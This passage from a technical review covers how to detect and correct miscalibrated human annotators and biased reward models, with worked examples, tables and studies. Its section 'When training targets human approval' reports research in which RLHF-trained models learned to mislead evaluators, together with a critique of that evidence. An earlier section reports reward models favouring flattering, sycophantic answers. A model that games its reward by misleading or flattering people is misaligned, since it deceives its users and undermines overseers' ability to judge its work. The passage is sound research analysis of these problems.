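| Random flips of 20% | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.14 |

With the sine distortion, no set of rewards can match all three comparisons. If annotators see each pair equally often, the best compromise puts the rewards of neighbouring responses 0.51 apart. The reward model then predicts that the better neighbour wins 63% of the time, when it really wins 58%. It predicts that the better response in the outer pair wins 74% of the time, when it wins 78%.

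The ranking stays correct here, but it can be wrong when annotators compare only some of the pairs. Suppose response X is two units better than a weak response, and annotators compare the two directly. Response Y is three units better than the weak response, but is linked to it only by a chain of three comparisons, each between responses one unit apart. Under the sine distortion, X's reward is 1.26 above the weak response's and Y's is only 3 × 0.33, or 0.99, above it, so the reward model ranks X above Y although Y is better.

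Random flips have the opposite effect. When 20% of labels are flipped at random, the log-odds for a direct comparison can't exceed 1.39, however much better one response is. A long chain of comparisons between responses of similar quality therefore makes the best one look better than a single direct comparison would. Under either distortion, the choice of pairs can affect the ranking. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because real reward models also apply what they learn from one prompt to others.

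### Do annotators overrate confident answers?

Most experiments on preference data look for bias towards particular features and rarely test calibration itself. The closest evidence comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers, who were told to look up facts online, then marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

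The last column below gives a rough measure of overprediction based on these rates. It is the log-odds that a response is correct according to the crowd, minus the log-odds according to the researchers.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Crowd's overprediction of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.63 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 1.73 |
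| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.67 |

The crowd overrated correctness in every case, and much more so when the response sounded authoritative. The authoritative responses seem to have contained more errors, yet workers found fewer. This fits a δ that depends on tone. The figures are imprecise because the 300 responses were split across five instructions, two of which varied the complexity of the language, leaving only about 60 responses for each. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

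The same experiments suggest that workers' general impression of a response can affect their judgment of its facts. Workers marked a response as less factual when it had been written for a different prompt, although its facts hadn't changed.

A confident tone may also make people prefer a response overall, but this is less certain. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this could be because better responses sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in other ways.

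### Biases in the reward models themselves

A reward model can favour a feature much more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they used a language model to write two versions of a response to each of 100 queries, with one version exaggerating the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

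The reward models scored the exaggerated version higher in more than 60% of cases. On these pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices, but −0.12 with people's choices.

The paper also reports that the models were "miscalibrated" on 39.4% of pairs. It uses the word to mean that they disagreed with the human majority, so the figure doesn't measure whether their probabilities match frequencies. Some of the disagreement must come from having only three judges. Where opinion splits 60–40, a majority of three judges picks the less popular response 35% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would disagree with those judges that often.

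To find where the biases came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one response used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. If the responses were otherwise equally good, these shares would correspond to a δ of 0.64 for lists and 0.18 for jargon. But lists may often be better, and people in the controlled test chose the version with a list about as often as the reward models did, so that preference looks like taste rather than error. Jargon is more troubling because the imbalance in the training data was small, yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the test pairs. Either the models exaggerated a weak pattern, or they learned the preference from something else correlated with jargon.

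Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the worse response had the unwanted feature. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and they did about as well as before on a general test of reward models. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models hadn't overvalued lists or flattery compared with people, so training against those features overcorrected. It seems important to measure what people want before deciding that a feature is a bias.

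Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models for a bias towards flattery, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the flattering responses had the higher average reward.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. As N grew, best-of-N selection produced more flattering answers on prompts where the reward model favoured flattery, and fewer on the other prompts. This supports the theory about optimization, but it doesn't show that annotators caused the tilt, because the experiment measured only the reward models. For evidence about annotators, they cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses matching a user's beliefs, even after accounting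 for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when people judge responses to their own prompts, since they may hold the same false belief as the prompt.

### When training targets human approval

Optimization can also make annotators less accurate. Selecting responses by an imperfect reward favours those whose reward happens to be too high, which is another example of regression to the mean.

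Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of such answers and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programs, the reward was passing two simple tests, which stood in for human approval.

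| Task | All evaluations that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

The outputs became more convincing without becoming much more correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found problems in the code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The training program had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, according to a language model that checked them. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right. These problems left the language model being trained little chance of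 learning to be correct.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues' figures still describe how often those outputs fooled those evaluators, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

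Evaluators also gave their confidence as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, which might have allowed the study to measure calibration. On the story questions, they accepted more wrong answers with full confidence after training. But Wen and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as probabilities, because they had designed the payments to discourage answers of 50%. For programs, an evaluator who claimed full confidence got $9 if she was right and $1 if she was wrong. Claiming 75% paid $4 or $2, and 50% always paid $2. If her chance of being right is p, full confidence pays 1 + 8p dollars on average and 75% pays 2 + 2p. Full confidence pays more whenever p exceeds one sixth, so an evaluator who wanted to earn the most would always have claimed it.

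The increase in errors still matters for calibration. The physician became miscalibrated after moving between wards because the same signs meant something different in each. Similarly, if training makes wrong answers as fluent and well argued as right ones, those qualities are no longer good evidence of correctness. A calibration curve fitted to the original model's answers may then be wrong for the trained model's answers.

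### Recording how strong a preference is

Many projects now have annotators rate how much better the chosen response is, with options such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". These grades could preserve information that a bare choice loses, but someone has to decide what number each grade stands for. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) describes three common methods that use numbers set by hand. One converts four grades into soft labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, which correspond to reward differences of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62 under Bradley–Terry. Whoever picks these numbers is in effect choosing γ for all the annotators.

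Another method multiplies the loss for each comparison by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the strength of the preference. If three annotators find B slightly better and one finds A significantly better, the two sides carry equal weight. An overextreme annotator who often writes "significantly better" therefore gets more influence than others, even if she is no more accurate. The third method requires the preferred response to score higher by a margin, for example three units for the strongest grade and none for the weakest.

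Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning from the data what each grade means, using a model that places thresholds along the scale of reward differences. Suppose "slightly better" covers differences from 0 to 1 and "significantly better" covers everything above 1. For a pair with a true difference of 1.5, the model adds random variation and gives a 62% chance of "significantly better", 20% of "slightly better" and 18% of a preference for the other response. On new comparisons, the method predicted the annotators' grade to within one step about 85% of the time. On standard tests, reward models trained this way performed about as well as those trained with the hand-set methods, or better.

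Learned thresholds can compensate for a habit that all annotators share. If everyone says "significantly better" too readily, the threshold for that grade moves down. But the thresholds are the same for all annotators, so they can't adjust for one person who exaggerates more than the rest. They also don't remove a preference for a confident tone, because the model learns to predict the annotators' grades and has no independent measure of quality.

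*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers preference strength from signals such as response time, since fast choices often indicate strong preferences. Asking annotators directly takes extra effort and requires them to judge their own certainty. The method ranks comparisons only within groups, for example those by the same annotator, so one person can be slower than another without affecting the result. The same approach should work for stated confidence, because any increasing distortion leaves the order of one annotator's answers unchanged. It would remove differences in γ between annotators, but not a bias that follows a feature. In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method needed 61–83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

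Asking annotators directly how confident they are may work better when they compare two responses than when they answer other kinds of questions. Pavlovic and colleagues cite research in which people showed little general overconfidence on two-choice questions but a lot when they gave numerical ranges. Choosing between two responses is a two-choice question, although judging an essay may differ from answering a quiz.

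Repeated votes could supply probabilities without anyone having to state their confidence, but few preference data sets have enough votes per pair. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead uses votes from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to train other models to judge responses. Gemini voted ten times on each pair in the test set and in the smaller of two training sets, so the share of votes could serve as a probability. The larger training set, with 50,000 prompts, has only one vote per pair. The resulting judges can be well calibrated to Gemini's votes but not to human preferences, for example if Gemini's votes consistently favor confident prose.

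## Which errors can be corrected, and what data does that take?

We can't tell whether an annotator is miscalibrated from her reported probabilities alone. Suppose she writes "90%" on half of her records and "10%" on the other half. The true probabilities could be 90% and 10%, 70% and 30%, or 60% and 2%. Any increasing distortion function g fits her reports perfectly, because we can always find true probabilities that g would have turned into 0.9 and 0.1. Collecting more reports from her doesn't help. Training a classifier on them helps only if we assume how the true probability p depends on a record's contents, because the classifier's output is also g(p).

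A correction therefore needs information from outside the reports, ideally the true class of some of the items. A fact about the whole data set, such as how common the class is, can also help, but one number fixes only one parameter. If we learn that half of this annotator's records show an infection, δ must be 0 in the linear-in-log-odds model, so she doesn't overpredict. But her γ could still have any value, so we don't know whether her "90%" means 90% or 60%.

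### Fitting a line to gold items

Many projects mix gold items, whose class they already know, into an annotator's work. With these items we can fit the correction

logit p̂ = γ′ · logit q + δ′

where p̂ is the corrected probability. The primes are a reminder that this line runs from the report to the truth. The usual fitting method is maximum likelihood, which picks the γ′ and δ′ that make the known classes most probable. A computer maximizes the sum, over all gold items, of

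y · ln p̂ + (1−y) · ln(1−p̂)

where y is 1 for members of the class and 0 for other items. This is ordinary logistic regression with the log-odds of the report as its only input.

Fitting the physician's 400 checked records gives γ′ = 0.52 and δ′ = −0.18. Her reports of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 become 0.21, 0.45, 0.56 and 0.72, which are close to the observed frequencies of 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70.

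The standard error of γ′ is about 0.06 here, but it would be about 0.2 if somebody had checked only 40 records. Plausible values would then run from about 0.1, which would mean nearly ignoring her reports, to 0.9, which would mean using them almost unchanged. One compromise is to estimate everybody's line together and pull each person's towards the group's, most strongly for people with few gold items. Han and Budescu describe a 2014 comparison on forecasting data in which this kind of model improved the forecasts slightly. The larger gain came from correcting each person's probabilities and then averaging them in log-odds.

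### Isotonic calibration

If the distortion isn't a straight line in log-odds, the fitted line will be wrong in places however many gold items there are. Isotonic calibration assumes only that a higher report never means a lower probability. It sorts the items by report and starts with each item's true class, 0 or 1. Wherever a value is higher than the next, it replaces both with their average, repeating this until the values never decrease.

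| Report | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After pooling 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After adding 0.7 to the pool | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the non-decreasing sequence with the smallest squared distance from the true classes. The method uses only the order of the reports, so reports of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 would have given the same result. It can therefore undo any increasing distortion. But it needs many more than six items, so the corrected probabilities of 0 and 1 in this example are not reliable.

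Ushio and colleagues prove how well the method estimates the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. That rate is the average, over all items, of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Each of their n items has a distorted soft label and one hard label drawn according to the true probability. If the distortion is increasing, the estimate is off by at most a constant times

n^(−1/3) + √(ln(1/η)/n)

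where η is the chance that the bound fails. The n^(−1/3) term shrinks slowly, since halving it takes eight times as many items.

When the reports also contain random errors with standard deviation σ, the bound has an extra term proportional to σ, which doesn't shrink as n grows. For vote shares, σ falls only with more votes per item. The theorem therefore gives only a weak guarantee for a data set with three votes per item, however large, although the actual error may be smaller than the bound.

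The guarantee depends on the correction method as well as on calibration. Ushio and colleagues give the example of two equally common classes that don't overlap, so a perfect classifier would make no errors. Replacing every soft label with 0.5 gives perfectly calibrated labels, but the lowest achievable error rate estimated from them is 50% instead of zero.

In a later paper, Ushio and colleagues extend the isotonic approach to the highest achievable AUC and the lowest balanced error rate. Both depend on how common the class is, which they estimate from the hard labels. Rare classes need more data. Even when the soft labels are undistorted and the class's frequency is known, the paper's error bound for the AUC is about five times larger for a class that makes up 1% of items than for one that makes up half.

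#### Which correction works best?

The true lowest error rate of a real data set is unknown, so Ushio and colleagues compared methods indirectly. They flipped known shares of the labels, which raises the lowest error rate by a predictable amount, and checked whether each estimate rose by that amount. The table gives the scores, multiplied by 1,000, for four of their six data sets, and lower scores are better. The review data contain the average review score and the accept-or-reject decision for each of 32,829 conference papers.

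| Correction | CIFAR-10 | Clothes | AbductiveNLI (language) | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| Platt scaling | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| 10 bins | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.11 |
| 100 bins | 3.3 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 0.56 |
| Beta calibration | 24.0 | 88.0 | 54.0 | 0.12 |

The binning methods replace each report with the observed frequency in its bin, so they depend on a good choice of bins. Platt scaling is logistic regression on the report instead of its log-odds. Beta calibration includes the linear-in-log-odds correction as a special case, and it did worse than isotonic calibration on five of the six data sets. This is likely because annotators often agree unanimously about pictures and sentences, and the fit then depends on how far the analyst moves vote shares of 0 and 1 inwards to keep their log-odds finite. The review scores, where beta calibration did well,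 are probably seldom that extreme. This suggests using the linear-in-log-odds correction for stated probabilities and another method for vote shares.

### A field experiment with 290 annotators

Epping and colleagues tested the log-odds correction on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts. A third of the images were gold items, and participants saw the right answer after each one. The rest stood in for production images, the ones a project needs labels for, and 20% of them showed blasts. The researchers split the app's users at random into four groups. Blasts made up 20% of the gold items for two groups and 50% for the other two. In each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability with a slider.

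For each participant who gave probabilities, the researchers fitted a correction line on the gold images. They then built crowd labels by averaging nine randomly chosen answers per image, and repeated the draw 100 times. In one version, they also fitted a line to the crowd's averages on the gold images and used it to correct the averages on the production images. The table shows the results for production images when 20% of the gold images were blasts.

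| Labels | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | about 58% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes or no | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, each corrected | about 55% | under 3% |
| Nine people, each corrected, then the average corrected | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting individuals seems to have backfired. Epping and colleagues say it can overcorrect when the class is rare and can be unstable when each person sees few gold items. A participant who labelled the minimum of 200 images saw about 67 gold items, only about 13 of them blasts.

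But a successful correction would also raise the miss rate, because even calibrated people miss many blasts when blasts are rare. At this prevalence, an observer with d′ = 1.5 who makes as few errors as possible misses 57% of the blasts and raises false alarms on 5% of the other cells. The corrected participants were close to that. Overall, about 14% of their labels were wrong, compared with 15–20% before the correction.

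These cautious probabilities become a problem when a project averages them. If people have partly separate evidence, like the two physicians who saw different tests, the average stays too close to the base rate. In one of the crowd data sets, roughly 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts, but a cut-off of 50% labelled all of them as normal cells. None of the images with an average below 14% were blasts. Correcting the averages moved them further from the base rate and put many blasts above 50%. The miss rate then fell as the crowd grew from one person to nine, whereas it stayed near 55% without the correction.

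The experiment doesn't show whether the individual corrections are worth making, because the researchers never applied the crowd correction to uncorrected probabilities. Using the crowd correction alone would be simpler and wouldn't require a minimum number of gold items per person.

Epping and colleagues also trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels and tested them on new images whose true classes were known. The networks mostly reproduced the errors in their labels. With 20% blasts among the gold items, the networks trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest blasts. Networks trained on yes-or-no crowd labels missed 24% of blasts, compared with 28% in the labels. Every set of networks was worse calibrated than its training labels, so a project would probably have to correct the network's probabilities as well.

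Two of the six authors work for Centaur Labs, which runs DiagnosUs, so they have an interest in showing that such platforms can produce good labels. The researchers rotated images of normal cells to get enough of them, so the production images came from only 300 different cells. The paper's margins of error come from resampling the same participants' answers, so they don't show how much the results would vary with other people or images. Still, the drop in misses from about 55% to 9% is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

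#### When gold items are more balanced than production items

When half of the gold items were blasts, participants' errors on production images were split much more evenly between misses and false alarms, even without correction. But a correction fitted on balanced gold items gives probabilities that are too high for production images.

The odds that an image shows a blast are the base-rate odds multiplied by a factor for the evidence. This factor is the same for gold and production images if the cells are of the same kinds in both and annotators can't tell which images are gold. The base-rate odds are 1 among the balanced gold items and 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, in production. We therefore have to divide the corrected odds by four, which means subtracting ln 4, or 1.39, from the log-odds:

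logit p(production) = logit p(gold) − ln 4

A corrected probability of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while 0.8 becomes 0.5 and 0.9 becomes 0.69. For other base rates, we take the log-odds of the corrected probability, add the log-odds of the production base rate and subtract the log-odds of the gold one. A project that corrects both individuals and the crowd should make this adjustment only once, at the end.

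Epping and colleagues applied the line fitted on balanced gold items directly to the production images. The resulting labels were still the best calibrated of their label sets in that condition, perhaps because most of the crowd's averages ended up close to 0 or 1, where dividing the odds by four changes little. Skipping the adjustment and keeping a cut-off of 50% amounts to treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital may want that weighting, but adjusting the probabilities and then lowering the cut-off to 20% would be clearer, because the adjusted values can still be read as probabilities in other uses.

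### Changing what annotators see and report

Preventing miscalibration would be better than correcting it, but Han and Budescu note that training people to be calibrated has proved difficult and often impractical, despite some successes. Feedback from gold items is a more modest tool. Balancing the gold items is most useful for yes-or-no labels, which have no stated probability to correct later. Balancing also makes corrections of stated probabilities more precise, because a participant who sees 67 gold items sees about 33 blasts in a balanced set instead of 13.

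Asking for probabilities helped even without a correction. When 20% of the gold items were blasts, crowds that gave probabilities missed far fewer blasts than crowds that answered yes or no, although individuals did about equally well with either format. Averaging can preserve the evidence of a confident minority. If four people say 90% and five say 30%, the average is 57%, but a yes-or-no vote would be five to four against.

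People also need a reason to report what they believe. Epping and colleagues scored the probabilities with a quadratic rule, in which the penalty grows with (y − q)². Someone who believes the chance of a blast is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%, so honest reporting gives the best average score. But only the top twelve people in each contest won money, with $30 for first place and $1 for eighth to twelfth, and someone who needs an unusually good score to win may gain by exaggerating. A perfect incentive would make reports honest, but they could still be miscalibrated.

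### Correcting with a known miss rate

Some projects have no gold items but have information about the data as a whole. Shinoda and colleagues work with data sets that have skewed confidence scores and members of only one class. They assume that the share of that class a good classifier would miss is known. Their method tries different powers. For each one, it raises every score to that power, trains a classifier on the results and measures the share of held-out members the classifier misses. It keeps the power that brings this share closest to the known figure.

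The table gives the accuracies, averaged over the nine opposing classes for the two sets of pictures.

| Data | Skewed scores | After correction | Unskewed scores | Ordinary training with both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping clusters | 61–71% | 76% | – | 76% |
| Clothes | 69% | 88% | 95% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71% | 81% | 84% | 92% |

The correction removed all of the skew for the clusters, where the researchers had created it with this same kind of power function. It removed only some of the skew for the pictures, which may not follow a power function.

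The method tolerates some error in the miss rate. In the overlapping clusters with the most severe skew, accuracy was still 73% with the rate halved and 75% with it raised by half. *Classification from Positive and Biased Negative Data with Skewed Labeled Posterior Probability* (Watanabe and Matsui, 2022) extends the method to data that also include an unrepresentative sample of the other class. Watanabe and Matsui found that underestimating the rate does more harm than overestimating it. When the classes overlapped heavily, halving the rate lowered accuracy from about 86% to 79–81%, while raising it by half left accuracy at 83–86%.

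The miss rate would be harder to obtain. Shinoda and colleagues took it from a classifier trained on data from both classes, but their method is meant to work without such data. In one of their motivating examples, a shop manager knows what share of customers leave, but this base rate doesn't directly give the share of loyal customers that a good classifier would misjudge.

The test on sleepy drivers is more realistic, because the miss rate for each driver came from the other two. Without the correction, the classifier classified every minute as alert. With it, the classifier scored 68, 49 and 51 for the three drivers on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines misses and false alarms. Ordinary training on both classes scored 60, 66 and 56, so the correction did better for the first driver and worse for the other two.

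### Using only the order of the reports

Another approach is to use only the order of the reported probabilities. If a physician gives one record 90% and another 60%, a classifier can learn to score the first record higher without taking either number literally. Nguyen, Valizadegan and Hauskrecht tested such methods in *Learning classification models with soft-label information* (2014), using 377 patient cases that three experts had labelled with their confidence. Soft labels raised the AUC most when there were few training cases.

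Besides the hard labels, the method uses pairs of records formed from the confidence scores, and it penalizes the classifier for each pair that it ranks in the wrong order or separates too narrowly. Overextremity, underextremity and overprediction change the scores but preserve their order, so the pairs stay the same. These errors therefore don't affect the pairwise part of the training, and the method needs no gold items to correct them.

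The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records, so 1,000 records make 499,500 pairs. In *Learning of Classification Models from Noisy Soft-Labels*, Xue and Hauskrecht reduce the number of constraints by sorting the records into bins and requiring only that the classifier place each record on the right side of every bin boundary. With 1,000 records and ten bins, that makes 9,000 constraints. This method also ignores the order of records within a bin, which random error is most likely to have reversed. They tested the methods on housing data after adding random errors of 10% and 30% to the soft labels. A method that fitted the probabilities directly lost much of its AUC, while the methods based on order or bins lost less. Because these errors were random and not miscalibration, the result shows a benefit beyond immunity to distortions that preserve the order of the labels.

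Order-based methods produce only a ranking, not probabilities, and any hard labels they use still carry the annotator's bias about where to set the cutoff between labels. They also have to compare judgments from the same annotator, as in *ResponseRank*.

### Correcting with several unreliable labels

Without true labels or outside facts, a project may still have several labels for each item. Hanada and Futami estimate each annotator's error rates from the pattern of agreement, under the independence assumptions already described, and use them to correct the labels. If an annotator says "yes" to a share b of members and a share a of non-members, they replace her label A, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", with

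(A − a)/(b − a)

With b = 0.9 and a = 0.2, a "yes" becomes 1.14 and a "no" becomes −0.29. These values make no sense for a single item, but their averages are right. If she says "yes" to 55% of a group, the average is (0.55 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.5, so half of the group are members.

Hanada and Futami used the corrected labels to recalibrate existing classifiers on four public data sets. Two to four simulated annotators labelled each item, with error rates that depended on the true class. The table gives the calibration error against the true labels, in percentage points, for a version that corrects the probabilities bin by bin.

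| Data | Before recalibration | Fitted to the average of the raw labels | Fitted to the corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6.6 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Credit default | 8.4 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Mortgages | 6.4 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Medical survey | 10.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |

On three of the four data sets, recalibrating against the raw labels gave worse results than not recalibrating. Corrected labels didn't guarantee an improvement either, since temperature scaling fitted to them raised the error on the medical survey to 12.1 points.

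The simulated annotators satisfied the method's assumptions exactly, but miscalibrated people don't, because they tend to share mistakes. Hanada and Futami also tried real labels, using three people per CIFAR-10 picture and reducing the classes to animals and vehicles. Fitting to the raw votes cut the calibration error measured against those votes from 2.8 points to 0.5, but increased the error against the original labels. Fitting to the corrected labels reduced the error against the original labels but increased it against the votes. This is encouraging, but animals and vehicles are easy to tell apart, so all three people can rarely have made the same mistake.

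### What carries over to preference data

Like reported probabilities, comparisons between two responses can't show by themselves whether annotators are biased. If annotators often choose the more confident response, they may be overrating confidence, or the confident responses may really be better. To tell which, a project needs trusted answers for some of the comparisons. For factual questions, someone can check which response is correct. If the goal is to predict what users prefer, a trusted answer requires many users' votes on the same pair.

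The trusted pairs have to differ in the suspected feature. With z again marking a confident tone, we can then fit

logit p̂ = γ′(rA − rB) + δ′(zA − zB)

where rA and rB are the reward model's scores. If the model overrates a confident tone by half a unit and is otherwise right, the fit gives γ′ = 1 and δ′ = −0.5. Fitting γ′ alone wouldn't remove the bias, and neither would isotonic calibration of the reward difference. Both can make the predicted probabilities match the trusted answers on average, but neither changes which response has the higher reward. Methods that use only the order of the annotators' preferences can't remove it either, and neither can error rates estimated from agreement if most annotators share the taste.

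Trusted comparisons are expensive, but a few of them can correct an estimate made from many cheap ones. Suppose annotators chose the confident response in 62% of 100,000 pairs. In a carefully checked sample of 200 pairs, they chose it in 60%, but the confident response was better in only 50%. Subtracting this ten-point bias gives an estimate of 52% for the whole set. If the annotators and the checks disagreed on 30% of the 200 pairs, the estimate has a standard error of nearly four percentage points, and another million cheap labels would barely reduce it.

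Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that the same limit applies to training. Any unbiased method of this kind has a minimum variance that depends on the number of trusted labels, except when the cheap labels' errors are perfectly predictable. They propose applying only part of the correction. When cheap labels are plentiful, the best share to apply is

squared bias / (squared bias + sampling variance)

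With a bias of ten points and a sampling error of three, that share is 100/109, or 92% of the correction. With a bias of two points, it is 4/13, or 31%. The method estimates these quantities during training. In tests on language models of up to three billion parameters, it did better than earlier methods when human labels were scarce. The cheap labels in these tests came from a model, and human labels were treated as the truth, so any bias the humans shared would have remained. To correct human bias, the cheap labels would have to come from ordinary annotators and the trusted labels from careful checks.

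Leaving a small bias uncorrected is reasonable if the goal is to predict preferences accurately. It is riskier if developers then train a language model against the reward, because that training can greatly amplify the bias.
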